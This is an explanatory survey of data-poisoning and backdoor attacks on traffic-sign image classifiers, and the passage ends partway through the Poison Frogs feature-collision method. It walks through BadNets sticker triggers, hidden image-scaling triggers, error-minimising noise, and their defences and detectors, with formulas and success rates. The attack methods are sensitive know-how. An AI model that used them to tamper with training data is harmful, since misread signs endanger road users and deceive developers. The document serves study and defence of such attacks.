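# Poisoned fine-tuning data and targeted errors in safety-critical image classifiers

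## How classifiers are fine-tuned on data from the road, and what an attacker can change

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that, after normal training, the model makes an error the attacker chose in advance. When the target is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, the altered pictures can look normal and carry correct labels, so a person checking them may notice nothing wrong. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. Traffic signs later became a common test case, partly because public datasets exist and partly because the danger of reading a stop sign as a speed limit is obvious.

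### From camera image to class

In software that reads road signs, detection finds a sign in the camera frame and draws a box around it, and classification identifies which sign it is. *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2015) describes the usual sequence, in which the system captures a frame, evens out the colours, narrows the search to part of the frame, computes features, detects signs and then classifies them. Many attack studies cover only the last step, starting from a sign already cut out of the frame.

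That cut-out is small. According to Linköping University, which recorded a Swedish dataset with a dashboard camera, a 90 cm motorway speed sign is about 50 pixels across from 30 metres away. Attack studies commonly resize every image to 32 × 32 pixels, as *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) did. With three colour values per pixel, each resized image is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

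A convolutional neural network, the standard tool for the job, passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, describe the stages of one such network. In each stage a convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each patch matches them, a non-linear function transforms the result, and a pooling layer lowers the resolution so that a slight shift of the sign matters less. Out of the final stage comes a shorter list of numbers, the image's features. If training has gone well, two photographs of stop signs have similar features even where their pixels differ a good deal. The last layer then turns features into a decision. Write f(x) for the features of image x. For each class k the last layer holds a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k, and computes a score

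s_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k.

The class with the highest score wins. Everything before the last layer, the f in the formula, is the feature extractor.

Sign classifiers are very accurate on clean pictures. Pavlitska and colleagues trained eight networks on each of two sign datasets and measured accuracies between 96.1% and 99.4% on German signs and above 99.2% on American ones. NIST notes that developers can usually use ordinary performance figures to detect poisoning that degrades a whole model, but an attack on one chosen picture barely changes those figures.

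### What the sign datasets contain

The German dataset is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues extracted the images from about ten hours of daytime video they filmed on German roads in 2010. It has 51,840 images of more than 1,700 physical signs, in 43 classes. Each physical sign appears in one "track" of 30 images taken as the car drives past, ranging from distant and indistinct to close and sometimes blurred. Each track goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, so a test score measures performance on physical signs that were absent from training. The raw recordings had 70 classes, but Stallkamp and colleagues removed every class with fewer than nine usable tracks, so the benchmark lacks the rare signs for which a driving company would most want extra data.

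For American signs, researchers use UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, which has 7,855 annotated signs of 47 types on 6,610 video frames. Some frames are in greyscale, and the smallest signs measure 6 × 6 pixels. Attack studies often keep only the 16 most common classes; the version that Pavlitska and colleagues used has 6,834 images. A high attack success rate on LISA therefore usually comes from testing a classifier that chooses among only 16 types of sign, nearly all photographed in sunny weather in California.

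### Why a trained model gets new data, and where it comes from

A classifier learns only the classes and conditions in its training data, but new ones keep appearing on the road, most obviously when a system is used in a new country. Møgelmose and colleagues note that 62 countries have ratified the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, whose signs rely on coloured borders and pictograms, whereas many American signs are white rectangles with text. A detector built for one kind of sign needs at least retraining before it works on the other. Authorities also introduce new signs, and road works bring temporary ones that no map contains. Rare situations leave little data behind, and Scale AI's *Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo Discusses Data-centric AI*, a summary of a talk by an executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, lists them among the cases for which developers must gather more. In all these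 cases, a developer can fine-tune the existing model, which means continuing to train it on the new pictures.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) outlines how the company retrains its models on data from the road. Automated systems and feedback from riders and communities first flag notable events. Waymo extracts the relevant recordings, has "auto-labelers" categorise them, retrains its models, and validates the result in simulation and then against its safety framework. One of the automated systems, the Critic, searches driving logs for poor behaviour. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company also generates better alternative behaviours from the flagged events and trains on those, so much of the cycle concerns how to drive rather than what a sign means. The same post describes a vision-language model,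 a network that handles both images and text, which Waymo fine-tunes on its driving data.

Tesla collects training data from its customers' cars. Under its *Customer Privacy Notice*, camera images stay in the vehicle by default. Owners who consent to data sharing also send "Fleet Learning" clips of at most 30 seconds, from which the company's software learns to recognise lane lines, street signs and traffic lights. The *Data Provision Disclosure* restricts these clips to "limited scenarios". Under the *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, Tesla collects data from the exterior cameras by default for riders in the early-access phase of its robotaxi service.

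Tesla could not do this in China because the Chinese government restricted the export of the footage and the US government did not allow training in China. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2025 that Tesla was looking at internet videos of Chinese streets and feeding them into its video training (Hetzner, *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*, 2025). A month later, he said that "publicly available video on the Internet of roads and signs in China" was used "to train in sim" (TMTPost, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Trained Self-Driving Tech in China Using Internet Videos*, 2025). The two statements differ on how directly the videos were used to train the network.

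An outsider's image could enter such a pipeline at several points, and what the outsider controls differs from one to the next.

- At the roadside, anyone can place or alter an object that fleet cameras will film. This gives control over the object but not over the pixels, which depend on distance, light and lens.
- A customer who shares data can also choose what the car drives past, and how often. Changing the recording itself would take a break-in to the car's software.
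- Someone who uploads a street video controls every pixel up to the moment of upload. Compression, cropping and resizing come afterwards, and any of them may wash out a delicate alteration.
- Inside the company or at a supplier, a person with access to storage or labelling tools can change images and labels alike.

An attacker might also influence the data more indirectly, through rider and community feedback, since a complaint about a junction could make Waymo more likely to pick recordings from it. This is a guess from the published outline, and nobody outside the company can say how much weight it gives to complaints.

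In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, Gupta and Passerone (2026) judge that poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline, while someone with a printed patch and a line of sight can attack a finished model. Their judgement is plainly right for attacks by insiders, but it fits attacks through public video less well. NIST cites research in which an adversary with modest funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. However, an outsider who cannot see which data the company selects for training does not know whether the poisoned data was included.

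### Three training procedures

Whether a poison works depends heavily on what the developer does with the data, and three procedures recur in the experiments.

In last-layer fine-tuning, the developer freezes the feature extractor and trains only the weights w_k and constants b_k. This takes little compute and suits small datasets. Because training doesn't change an image's features, an attacker who knows the extractor can compute in advance where a poison image will lie in feature space.

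End-to-end fine-tuning starts from the same trained network but updates all layers. This changes the features during training, so a poison image that starts close to another image in feature space may no longer be close to it by the end.

Training from scratch starts with random values in every layer, so the attacker has no existing feature extractor to target and must predict the outcome of the whole training run.

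Waymo does not say in its posts which layers it changes during fine-tuning. It also describes a move from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones, so the small stand-alone sign classifier studied in the literature is better understood as a simplified model of one function in a modern vehicle than as a separate component of a robotaxi.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Suppose an attacker wants a car's image classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker could do this in three ways, which differ in what the attacker changes and when.

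In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data. The attacker takes a few ordinary photographs of speed-limit signs, the base images, and changes their pixels slightly. The resulting poison images go into the training set under the label "speed limit". This is called clean-label poisoning because an honest annotator would give each image the same label. After training, the model assigns one particular photograph of a stop sign, the target image, to "speed limit", the intended class. The target image is unaltered and was never in the training data.

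According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small yellow sticker, to some of the stop signs in the training data and labels those pictures "speed limit". The model learns to associate the sticker with that label. It still reads bare stop signs correctly, but it misreads a real stop sign when someone puts such a sticker on it. Clean-label backdoors also exist, but they typically require more poison images.

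An evasion attack does not change the training data. The attacker studies a finished model, works out which marks would cause an error and applies them to the sign. Eykholt and colleagues did this with black and white stickers on road signs, in an experiment that NIST describes. A sticker can be used in either a backdoor or an evasion attack, and a photograph of the sign is not enough to tell which. In a backdoor attack, the sticker works because the attacker altered the training set.

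### The attacker's position

Reports of successful poisoning mean little until one knows what the attacker was allowed, and four conditions settle most of it.

The first consideration is how many training images the attacker can add or alter, and whether the attacker can see the rest. Poisoning one image in ten requires far more access than poisoning one in a thousand.

The second condition is control of labels. An attacker who can write labels can usually succeed by adding a few copies of the target under the wrong label. This is why, as NIST observes, research on targeted poisoning mostly assumes that the attacker cannot write labels. The assumption matches a pipeline in which the developer's annotators or auto-labelling software assign the classes. However, auto-labelling software can itself mislabel an altered picture, and the poison would then carry a wrong label that the attacker did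 not have to write.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows it fully, a grey-box attacker knows the architecture (the arrangement of layers) but not the trained values, and a black-box attacker knows neither. NIST uses "gray-box" more loosely, for anything between white-box and black-box. An attacker without full knowledge can train a substitute model, craft the attack on it, and hope that the victim's model responds the same way.

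The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change, which limits how visible the alteration can be. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of 255. For example, if ε = 8/255 and a pixel in the red of a stop sign has values of 190 for red, 30 for green and 45 for blue, the attacker may set red anywhere from 182 to 198, green from 22 to 38 and blue from 37 to 53. Each value can change by about 3% of the full range in either direction, which most people would not notice in a photograph.

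The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8/255. Suppose a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of average size 0.01. Changing the three color values of one pixel within this limit could move the score by about 0.001. Changing every pixel, each in the direction that helps the attacker, could move it by (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they behave enough like them over small changes that many small pixel changes can still add up to a large change in the score.

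The limit ε does not apply to stickers, which are meant to be visible, so for backdoors the size and position of the trigger matter instead. Gupta and Passerone use ε differently, for the number of altered training samples, which is the first condition above rather than the fourth.

### Four ways an attack may carry over

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the class that the attacker wanted. This rate applies only to the conditions of the experiment. Attack transfer is success under other conditions, and is unrelated to "transfer learning", a common name for fine-tuning. Four kinds of attack transfer matter for a car.

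An attacker who uses a substitute model relies on the attack transferring to the victim's network. NIST, citing work by Demontis and colleagues, reports that transfer depends on the victim model's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Vulnerability varied widely in an evasion test by Pavlitska and colleagues, who printed inconspicuously altered stop signs, made separately for each network, and moved a camera towards them. Of three networks trained on LISA, the first gave the attacker's class in 100% of cases, the second in 52% and the third in none. The first architecture gave the attacker's class in under 2% of cases when trained on GTSRB instead. The test did not involve poisoning or measure transfer as such, but it suggests that a result from one network and one dataset may not hold for sign classifiers in general.

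A poison made for a frozen feature extractor transfers to other training procedures if it still works when the developer trains all layers or trains the model from scratch.

A car photographs a sign more than once, so it matters whether a poison transfers to other views of the target. The 30 images in a GTSRB track differ in size, sharpness, lighting and angle, and a poison that changes the model's prediction for only one of them has little effect on the road.

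The classifier's output then goes to the driving system. Møgelmose and colleagues argue that a usable sign reader must group detections of the same physical sign, and that this may improve classification because it can then draw on several images. Waymo uses detailed maps as well as cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar, and a separate layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. A misread stop sign would make the car run the junction only if all of these safeguards failed to correct the error. Tesla's cars have no lidar and, according to Hetzner, perceive their surroundings with cameras alone, so they have fewer independent sources that could contradict a misread sign.

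## Traffic-sign classifiers trained on tampered data

Researchers have been tampering with the training data of traffic-sign classifiers since 2017, and their alterations have become much harder to see. The early work used a visible sticker and a false label. Since then, one group has hidden the sticker inside a larger picture, and another has replaced it with faint noise over the whole image. Each stealthier method also required the attacker to meet a new condition, and how much the results matter to a developer who fine-tunes a model on pictures from the road depends on these conditions.

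### A sticker and a false label

In *BadNets* (2019, first circulated in 2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a developer who lacks the computing power to train a network and pays a contractor to do it. The developer tests the finished network on pictures the contractor has never seen and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The contractor is the attacker, and can add any picture under any label, adjust the training settings or even set the network's weights by hand. This attacker has far more control than someone at the roadside or someone who uploads a street video.

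Gu and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten digits before road signs. They copied some of the training digits, lit a single pixel in each copy's bottom right corner, changed the labels and added the copies to the training set. The retrained network gave the false label to more than 99% of test digits with the lit pixel. In the version that made the network label one chosen digit as another, the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when altered copies made up only a tenth of the training set.

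Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of American traffic signs to train Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and classifies the signs in a frame. The network had to distinguish only three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. Software pasted the trigger onto training images and scaled it to the size of the sign, but could not tilt it to match the sign's angle. They then labelled the stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs and trained the network.

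The network poisoned with the yellow-square sticker classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing that sticker as speed-limit signs. The rate was 94.2% for the bomb sticker and 93.7% for the flower. On clean images, average accuracy was 89.3% for the yellow-square network, 87.1% for the bomb network and 90.2% for the flower network, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on untampered data. A developer who checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted the yellow-square network.

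The averages hide a drop in one class, however. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the class assigned to the false examples, fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A developer who compared the results by class might well have questioned the drop.

A sticker lowers accuracy somewhat even without poisoning, because it covers part of the sign. Gu and colleagues measured this in another version of the attack, which gave stickered signs random wrong labels. The yellow square lowered the accuracy of a network trained on untampered data from 90.0% to 82.0%. The poisoned network classified only 1.3% of the same stickered images correctly, so covering part of the sign explains little of the attack's effect.

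Finally, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This one photograph shows that a trigger pasted into images by software can also work as a real piece of paper, but not how often it does. Researchers later tested that using physical objects as triggers.

The procedure is still a standard test. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows it, adding a white 3 × 3 pixel square and a false label to between 5% and 20% of the training images.

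### The American network retrained on Swedish signs

Many developers start from a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to a related task. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a backdoor would survive this adaptation. They had reason to expect that it would, because developers often leave the convolutional layers unchanged. In the last convolutional layer of the poisoned sign network, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present.

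Gu and colleagues therefore simulated a developer who unknowingly reuses a poisoned network. They took the poisoned network trained on American signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the three layers after them from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes. This is close to last-layer fine-tuning, but retrains two more layers. For comparison, they did the same with an unpoisoned network trained on American signs.

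On Swedish signs without the trigger sticker, the network derived from a poisoned model reached 74.9% accuracy, slightly more than the 72.7% of the baseline network, which was derived from a clean model. With the sticker present, the poisoned network's accuracy fell 13.3 points to 61.6%, while the baseline's fell only 2.5 points to 70.2%. The difference of nearly 11 points is the best estimate of the inherited backdoor's effect, although it varied between classes. On warning signs, the sticker lowered accuracy by 17 points even in the baseline network, and by 23 in the poisoned one.

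The attacker could strengthen the effect before handing the network over. Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by a factor k and repeated the Swedish retraining. Accuracy on stickered signs was 45.1% with k = 20 and 30.8% with k = 100. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% and 59.4%, so an attacker who sets k too high risks having the developer reject the network. The abstract of *BadNets* reports a 25% drop in accuracy after retraining. That figure fits the amplified network with k = 20, which scored 45.1% on stickered signs against 70.2% for the honest network, and it overstates the effect of the unamplified backdoor.

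After the retraining, the attacker also lost control over the error. In the American test, the classifier labeled stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. In the Swedish test, Gu and colleagues counted any wrong class as a successful attack, and the classifier still labeled most stickered signs correctly.

This experiment fine-tuned a poisoned model on clean data, so it does not show what happens when a clean model is fine-tuned on a few poisoned pictures. It does show that carefully checking new road pictures will not remove a backdoor that came with the downloaded network, at least while the convolutional layers stay frozen. Amplifying the neurons requires direct access to the weights, which an attacker cannot get by adding pictures to a dataset.

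### Pictures that change when they shrink

The *BadNets* training data visibly contains stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled "speed limit". An attacker can hide the square from someone inspecting the full-size images. Networks accept images of one fixed size, so software must shrink larger ones before training, and common methods ignore most of the pixels. The attacker can therefore change only the pixels that the software keeps, so that the square appears after shrinking. Xiao and colleagues introduced this technique in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) and used it to cause misclassifications in commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu and others, even though those services did not disclose their scaling settings.

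Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, illustrate the cause with a row of nine pixels. The scaling software averages the third and fourth pixels to produce the first pixel of the smaller row, and takes the next one from the seventh. The other six have no influence. An attacker can therefore control the whole smaller row by changing only the three that do, which leaves two thirds of the original row unchanged.

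The simplest scaling method, nearest-neighbour, copies single pixels from a regular grid without averaging. When it shrinks a picture from 800 × 800 pixels to 64 × 64, it reads 4,096 of 640,000 pixels, or about one in 156. To make an 8 × 8 pixel trigger appear in the small picture, an attacker has to change 64 pixels in the large one, or 0.01 per cent. The changed pixels are about a dozen pixels apart, and people overlook them at normal viewing size.

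For methods that weigh several pixels together, the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem. Write S for the innocent large picture, H for the small picture that the network should see, and Δ for the changes to S. The attacker looks for the smallest Δ, measured by the sum of its squared values, such that

|scale(S + Δ) − H| ≤ ε for every pixel of the small picture,

while all pixel values stay between 0 and 255. Here ε is not the perturbation budget but a limit on the mismatch between the shrunken picture and H, and a few pixels of S may change completely. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the output size but nothing about the network, so transfer between networks is hardly an issue at this stage.

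Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined image-scaling attacks with the *BadNets* procedure. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and enlarged the pictures to 256 × 256 pixels so that the images could be scaled down. With a black square as the trigger and 5% of the training pictures altered, the attack succeeded almost every time, and hiding the square did not lower its success rate. The strong contrast left some odd noise where the square lay, but they judged that a quick inspection would probably miss it. They also noted that an attacker could hide the trigger in training data for road signs and later put a real one on a sign, which requires no image scaling.

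### Three hidden attacks on German signs

In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues (2025), from the German Aerospace Center and Radboud University, built their training set from the GTSRB traffic-sign benchmark. They kept two of the 30 images in each track, enlarged them to 800 × 800 pixels, and added rotated, sheared, cropped and relit versions until they had 108,828 training images. They then reduced these to 64 × 64 with nearest-neighbour scaling. A network with eight convolutional layers, trained on clean data, reached 97.14% accuracy on the test images.

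In the variant closest to *BadNets*, Reif and colleagues hid a yellow patch in images of all kinds of signs and changed the labels to "100 km/h". They randomly varied the patch's shape, shade, size and position so that the network would later respond to a real sticker in unpredictable lighting. With 5% of the images altered, the network classified 99.03% of test images with the patch as 100 km/h signs. Its accuracy on clean images was practically unchanged, at 97.08%. Although the patch is hidden, an inspector could still detect the attack from the labels, because stop signs and roundabout signs would be marked "100 km/h".

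Another variant left the labels unchanged but altered the training images so that every priority-road sign became a give-way sign when the image was shrunk, and vice versa. The trained network misread 98.41% of priority-road signs as give-way signs and 99.58% of give-way signs as priority-road signs. Reif and colleagues call this a clean-label attack, which is accurate for a person looking at the large images. But the network receives only the shrunken images, in which give-way signs are labelled "priority road" and vice versa, so the attacker has in effect falsified the labels. The swap also required altering every image in both classes, and overall accuracy dropped to 84.94%, with almost no correct answers in either class, so any test on clean signs would expose it.

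The most interesting variant avoids both weaknesses. Reif and colleagues hid a green rectangle of fixed size, shade and position in some of the 100 km/h signs and in no other signs. The labels were correct before and after scaling. The network learned to associate the rectangle with the 100 km/h class so strongly that it later assigned other signs to that class when they contained the rectangle.

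| Share of images altered | Yellow patch, false labels: read as 100 km/h | Yellow patch: clean accuracy | Green rectangle, true labels: read as 100 km/h | Green rectangle: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.03% | 97.08% | 22.85% | 96.47% |
| 10% | 99.75% | 95.14% | 79.26% | 96.50% |
| 30% | not tested | not tested | 93.46% | 95.66% |
| 50% | 99.95% | 94.78% | 99.81% | 97.03% |
| 70% | 99.92% | 92.32% | 99.86% | 96.55% |

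In the table, shares for the yellow patch are percentages of the whole training set, while those for the green rectangle are percentages of the 100 km/h class, which makes up 3.30% of the set. So 30% of that class is about 1% of all the data, or roughly 1,100 images. Since Reif and colleagues never tried the yellow patch on fewer than 5% of all images, the table does not show that true labels make an attack less efficient per altered image. The success rates are also slightly inflated, because the test includes genuine 100 km/h signs, about 3.6% of the total, which count as successes.

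Reif and colleagues then put real stickers on real signs. A separate network, YOLOv8, located the sign in each photograph, and the poisoned classifier identified it. With a yellow sticker, the sign was classified as 100 km/h with high confidence. With a pink or green sticker, or none, it was classified correctly. They describe the effect as reliable across lighting, angles and distances, but they don't say how many signs or photographs they tested, so the claim is hard to compare with the benchmark percentages. The green rectangle also worked as a physical object, but its shade and position had to be close to those in the training data. This is expected, because only the yellow patch had varied during training.

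*The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification* (Reif, 2024), an earlier and longer account of the same work, includes heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the classifier. The heat map follows the outlines of the sign unless the image contains a trigger, in which case it concentrates on the trigger.

How much of this applies to cars depends on image size. Signs cropped from dashboard-camera footage are often smaller than 64 × 64 pixels. Software then has to enlarge them, which leaves no ignored pixels in which to hide anything. The attack was possible in the German experiment because Reif and colleagues first enlarged small benchmark images to 800 × 800 pixels. A developer who collects large photographs of signs from the internet is more exposed than one who crops signs from fleet video. Software that shrinks whole camera frames before looking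 for signs might also be vulnerable, but Reif and colleagues did not test this.

### Stopping a scaling attack

A developer can prevent scaling attacks by choosing a method that gives every pixel equal weight, such as area scaling. When area scaling shrinks a picture from 800 to 64 pixels per side, each new pixel is the average of about 156 old ones. To shift that average by 100 levels through a single source pixel, an attacker would have to change that pixel by about 15,600 levels, but it can change by at most 255. The attacker would instead have to change most of the 156 pixels substantially, which would make the trigger visible in the large picture too. The main drawback of area scaling is that it is slower. Cropping a picture before scaling it can also spoil the attack, because the grid then falls on different pixels, and Reif recommends shrinking in several steps for the same purpose.

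These measures do not correct false labels. Reif points out that if the yellow patch vanishes, the training set still contains other signs labelled "100 km/h", and the model still learns from them, though less precisely than the attacker intended. The green-rectangle variant is harder for a human inspector to notice but easier to neutralise, because prevention leaves a correctly labelled picture of a 100 km/h sign, which is harmless.

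Detecting an attempted attack is harder. The altered pixels lie at regular intervals, and this regularity produces peaks in a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Reif and colleagues saw such peaks in their altered images, but also in harmless images that had been shrunk beforehand, even by half, so the method raises false alarms.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) addresses part of this problem by calculating in advance where an attack's frequency peaks must lie. This frequency check caught every attack that replaced the entire picture and 90% of those that altered a small area, but an attacker who knew about it could evade it. A second check compares the pixels that the scaler uses with their neighbours. It caught at least three quarters of the attacks on small areas and was harder for an informed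 attacker to evade, so the paper recommends using both.

### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Hidden triggers still depend on someone placing an object on a sign. Another line of work uses no triggers and instead makes the training data itself harder to learn from. It began as a way to protect privacy. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people post photographs of themselves that a company could not use to train a face-recognition system. They added faint noise to the photographs, designed to lower the network's error during training rather than raise it.

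This works because training is driven by error. After each batch of pictures, the training procedure computes a loss L, a number that is large when the network's answers are far from the labels, and adjusts the weights so as to reduce it. If the loss is already close to zero, the weights hardly change. The attacker therefore looks for noise δ that makes the right answer as easy as possible:

minimise over θ [ minimise over δ of L(F(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε.

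Here F is the whole network, θ its weights, x a training image and y its label. This is a min-min problem because both steps minimize the same loss. Adversarial training, a common defence against evasion attacks, instead solves a min-max problem, in which the inner step finds noise that raises the loss and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that noise.

In practice the attacker alternates between the two steps. They train their own network for a few rounds while holding the noise fixed. Then they hold the network fixed and adjust each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, cutting back any change that exceeds ε. They repeat this until the network's training accuracy passes a set threshold, then release the pictures with the final noise added.

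The noise can differ from picture to picture, or all pictures of a class can share one pattern. With a shared pattern, the stop signs vary in size, light and angle but the noise on them is always the same, so the network learns to recognise the noise and learns little about the sign. Stop signs on the road don't carry the pattern, which leaves the network little basis for recognising them. Huang and colleagues found that even random noise had this effect when a whole class shared it. Stopping the training early could counter random noise but not error-minimising noise.

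Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to GTSRB and to a smaller Chinese dataset with 3,336 training images in 58 classes. They gave each class its own noise pattern and used ResNet-18 both to generate the noise and as the victim model. The table shows accuracy on clean images after training on fully altered data, and after training with each of two remedies.

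| Dataset and noise limit ε | Clean training data | Altered data | Altered data with augmentation | Altered data with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, 4/255 | 99.90% | 52.10% | 99.86% | 98.93% |
| German, 8/255 | 99.90% | 22.38% | 99.59% | 98.87% |
| German, 16/255 | 99.90% | 10.6% | 96.05% | 91.52% |
| Chinese, 4/255 | 98.56% | 70.26% | 98.32% | 94.96% |
| Chinese, 8/255 | 98.56% | 45.44% | 98.32% | 95.20% |
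| Chinese, 16/255 | 98.56% | 25.18% | 98.08% | 96.04% |

Accuracy fell from 99.90% to 10.6% only with the strongest noise, which Hapuarachchi and colleagues describe as slightly visible. With noise that people can barely see, the German classifier still identified about half the signs correctly.

A more serious limitation is the share of data that the attacker must control. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues altered 95% of the training set and left 5% clean, accuracy was back above 90%. Huang and colleagues had observed the same on CIFAR-10 and explained why. Their network reached about 87% accuracy with 80% of the pictures altered, and 84% when trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered pictures contributed little but did almost no damage, because the network learned what it needed from the clean ones. If a company adds new road pictures to a large stock of old ones, noise of this kind in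 the new pictures would mostly just keep them from improving the classifier.

Huang and colleagues altered every training picture of birds and no others. The resulting network misclassified almost all clean pictures of birds, while its performance on the other classes barely changed. By analogy, a supplier who provides all the examples of a newly introduced sign could cause the model to misclassify that sign, but could not choose which wrong label the model gave it.

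### Undoing the noise

Hapuarachchi and colleagues propose augmentation as a remedy, which means training on transformed copies of the pictures. They converted pictures to greyscale, randomly shifted their brightness and hue, and inverted all their colours. Greyscale replaces each pixel's three colour values with a single one, which destroys any pattern that depends on differences between the three. On German signs, greyscale alone was sufficient against the two weaker noise levels, but they needed all three transformations to get accuracy back to 96.05% against the strongest. Signs may be a favourable case, because their shapes and symbols remain legible without colour. On CIFAR-10, the four augmentation techniques that Huang and colleagues tried brought accuracy to 58.51% at best.

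The procedure requires the developer to measure accuracy on clean pictures after each round of training and add another transformation if the result is too low. In the German experiment, the clean set had 7,842 pictures. A developer with that many could add some of them to the training data instead. All of them would make up a fifth of the enlarged set, and the experiment found that a twentieth is enough to restore most of the accuracy. Augmentation is more useful to a developer who has enough trusted pictures for a test but too few for training.

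Adversarial training also helped, though less, and it required more computation. Fu and colleagues had explained why it works in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022). Error-minimising noise lowers the loss on the altered picture, but a further small change to that picture can raise the loss again. Adversarial training searches for such changes, which gives the network something to learn. Fu and colleagues also designed noise that keeps the loss low even under adversarial training, by adding a third, maximising step to the optimisation. Hapuarachchi and colleagues tested their remedies only against the original noise, so the high figures in the table may not hold for the stronger kind.

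They also built a detector, a small network with two convolutional layers that classifies single pictures as poisoned or clean. Half of its training and test pictures carried the noise. It classified 99.97% correctly at the strongest noise level and 99.11% at the weakest, which people can hardly see. These are good results for an attack the detector has seen examples of, but they give little reason to expect the same accuracy on unfamiliar noise. The detector would also be less useful if poisoned pictures were rare. If it errs equally often on clean and poisoned pictures, an error rate of 0.89% means about 890 false alarms in 100,000 clean pictures. That is a small nuisance when half the data is poisoned, but an inspector looking for only ten poisoned pictures would have to find them among about 900 flagged ones.

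Error-minimising noise would not help an attacker with access to only ten pictures, and none of the three sign experiments shows what such an attacker could do instead. The green rectangle comes closest, with correct labels and about 1% of the data, but it still requires over a thousand altered images and a sticker on the road. Quiring and Rieck came closer to causing a single chosen error, using pictures of animals and vehicles. They blended one picture, for example of a dog, into several pictures of cats at 30% opacity, kept the label "cat", and hid the dog with the scaling trick. After training, the network tended to classify the original dog picture as a cat, and did so more often when they had blended more pictures. Without the scaling trick, the dog is visible in the training pictures. An attacker who wants to hide the dog without that trick has to make the cat pictures resemble the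 dog in the network's features while they still look like cats, a method known as feature collision.

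## One altered image and a retrained last layer

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced feature collision in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They assume an attacker who knows the victim's network and its weights but not the training data. They consider this realistic because many developers use a published network, such as Inception or ResNet, as a feature extractor.

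Finding an effective poison directly takes a lot of computation. To judge one candidate, the attacker would have to train the victim's model on it and check how the model classifies the target, then repeat both steps after every small change to the picture. Feature collision avoids this repeated training. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) describes it as a heuristic suited to fine-tuning.

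### The objective and the two steps

Write t for the target image and b for the base image, with f(x) again standing for the features of image x. The poison is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term adds up the squared differences between the features of x and those of the target. When it is small, the last layer receives almost the same numbers for x and the target. The second term adds up the squared differences in pixel values between x and the base image, and β sets how much these count. With β = 0, the target itself would be a perfect match, but an honest annotator would give it its true label. With a very large β, the best x is the untouched base image, which does no harm. The attacker needs a β in between, so that x still looks like the base image but has features close to the target's.

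Shafahi and colleagues start from the base image and alternate between two steps. The forward step moves the picture's features towards the target's:

x̂ = x − λ∇L(x), where L(x) = ‖f(x) − f(t)‖².

The gradient ∇L(x) lists how quickly L rises as each pixel value increases, and λ is the step size. To compute it, the attacker has to trace the effect of every pixel through all layers of the extractor, and this is why the attack requires the network's weights. The backward step then pulls the picture back towards the base image:

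new x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ).

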